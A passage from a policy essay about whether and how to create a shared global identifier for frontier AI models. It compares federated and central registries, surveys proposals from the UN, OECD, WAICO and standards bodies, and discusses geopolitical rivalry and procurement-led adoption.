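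A developer might never register its model, and no design can fix this for every model without a law, such as a rule that customers may use only registered models. For an open model, an issuer can download the weights, calculate the hash and create the entry without the developer's help. For a closed model, it could only open a provisional entry under the public name, as it might have done for Ox Alpha. In a federated system, issuers in two countries might each register the same model and give it two numbers, but with a few dozen models a year, a clerk could find and merge the duplicates.

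The federated design does best in these tests and would also do less harm if it failed. If its members stopped cooperating, their prefixes would keep their identifiers distinct, and a mapping table could join their separate registries. If a single registry split in two, each half might issue FM-0004 to a different model. Someone would still have to assign the prefixes in a federated design, and governments could fight over who deserves one. Using ISO country codes, as the DNS does, would avoid that decision, although an issuer for the whole EU or for an international body would need an exception.

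### What international bodies have proposed

As of early December 2026, no global identifier for frontier models exists, and none of the main international bodies seems to have proposed one. Their proposals cover research, testing, reporting and standards, and several would benefit from such an identifier.

The UN created an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance with resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's preliminary report, from the same month, is an evidence-based assessment of AI's capabilities, risks and effects. Neither body has the job of registering models. The September call by national leaders for an oversight body goes further, but it is about tests and incident reports rather than registration.

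Besides its common incident form, the OECD collects voluntary reports from developers on how they manage risk, but these describe a company's practices more than its individual models. The international network of AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members and without China, has run joint tests to see whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. These tests require every institute to use the same version. A handful of institutes can agree on a version by e-mail, so they have felt little need for a public identifier.

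Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO now has 38 founding members. The foreign ministry's spokesman said in November that China had been the first to ratify the agreement and that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik.

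RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. A model registry is not among them, though the first two could easily cover a numbering format. *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (Fu, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, reports that the accompanying conference also produced initiatives on interoperability and trust among AI agents. Observers disagree about how WAICO relates to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) calls it an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's earlier initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates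 first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Both could be right, since the agreement invokes the UN Charter but creates an independent body based in Shanghai.

Standards bodies are the most natural place for a common format because they already bring Chinese, American and European engineers together. At a summit in Seoul in December 2025, the ISO, the ITU and the International Electrotechnical Commission promised to work together on AI standards, according to ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*. The promise is general and does not mention numbering models. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) point to a collection of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and complain that companies no longer know which to follow.

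One lesson from other industries is to agree early on definitions and measurements. Nanotechnology regulators, for example, first needed a way to decide what counted as a nanomaterial. "Model" needs a similar definition. A short standard that defined a model, a version and a copy would be useful even if governments never agreed on who should issue the identifiers.

### Do states want leverage more than shared records?

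Sceptics can point to much recent diplomacy. In August 2026, *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the State Department had drafted a letter asking partner countries to choose between the American coalition and WAICO. Stanciuc quotes the letter's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", but notes that the draft was unsent at the time and named neither China nor WAICO, so it is better evidence of what some officials wanted than of settled policy.

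China makes its own version of the argument in a position paper that it took to the UN in July, which says that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty". Beijing has also considered restricting foreign access to Chinese models, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), a brief news item that gives no details. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, treat meetings about AI governance as a contest for influence that the United States could lose. A government that thinks this way will see a neutral registry as a missed chance to gain influence or as a trap.

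This is a strong argument against pooling test results, training details or the power to approve models. It is a weaker argument against a shared identifying number, which would not have reduced Washington's power over Anthropic in June and might have made the order clearer. Russia and China have similarly kept the shared domain names while blocking many of the sites behind them.

The sceptics are right, however, that a number could be used to shut out competitors if the law required one for access to data centres or public contracts. Whoever issued the numbers could simply delay a rival's application. Neither Washington nor Beijing would give a foreign body that power over companies such as OpenAI or Alibaba. Giving each state its own issuer would remove that danger. Each government could still ban foreign models at home, but it could not stop them from having a number.

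The countries between the two camps have the most to gain from a shared identifier. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Its officials could receive one warning from Washington and another from Shanghai and not realise that both were about the same model. But such countries have the least power to make the larger ones agree.

A shared identifier may not need a treaty. Wasi and colleagues cite the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. It became a standard requirement after an American executive order and later purchasing rules, without international negotiation. Governments that buy AI services could likewise refuse any contract that does not state the model's identifier. This would reach only companies that want to sell to governments, and the largest buyer would largely decide the format.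 Wasi and colleagues also warn that big companies can capture standards and use them to keep smaller ones out.

A narrow agreement is also more plausible than a broad one. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026) favour international cooperation one domain at a time. Incident reports would be a sensible first domain for a shared identifier, because confusing one model with another does the most obvious harm there, and governments could agree on them while still disagreeing about other issues.

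### Could the world manage without a global identifier?

There are only a few dozen frontier models, and specialists know them by name. Developers could put their dated version names under their own internet domains, as in C2PA's example, and open models can also be identified by their hashes. On this view, a global registry would duplicate what companies already do.

This is a good argument against a large new organisation, but the existing names fail to identify models when people most need them to. A hospital, for example, may know only a reseller's brand or an alias that now points to a different model.

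Web addresses also depend on a company continuing to maintain them. If a developer changes its name and lets the old domain expire, a stranger can register it and publish any record there. And if a developer kept an old number for a changed model, nobody could appeal, as they can with CVE numbers.

Most of these defects are easy to fix. Developers could issue their own identifiers, as software makers do for CVE, if they never reused one, added an entry whenever the weights changed, and sent a copy of each record to somebody else. This would still be a federated system, with companies instead of governments as the first issuers. It would probably work well for Anthropic and Zhipu, which have reputations to protect and customers who ask questions. It would not work for a developer like Wren's, which would rather not have an identifier, so some authority would still need the right to issue one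 without the developer's consent.
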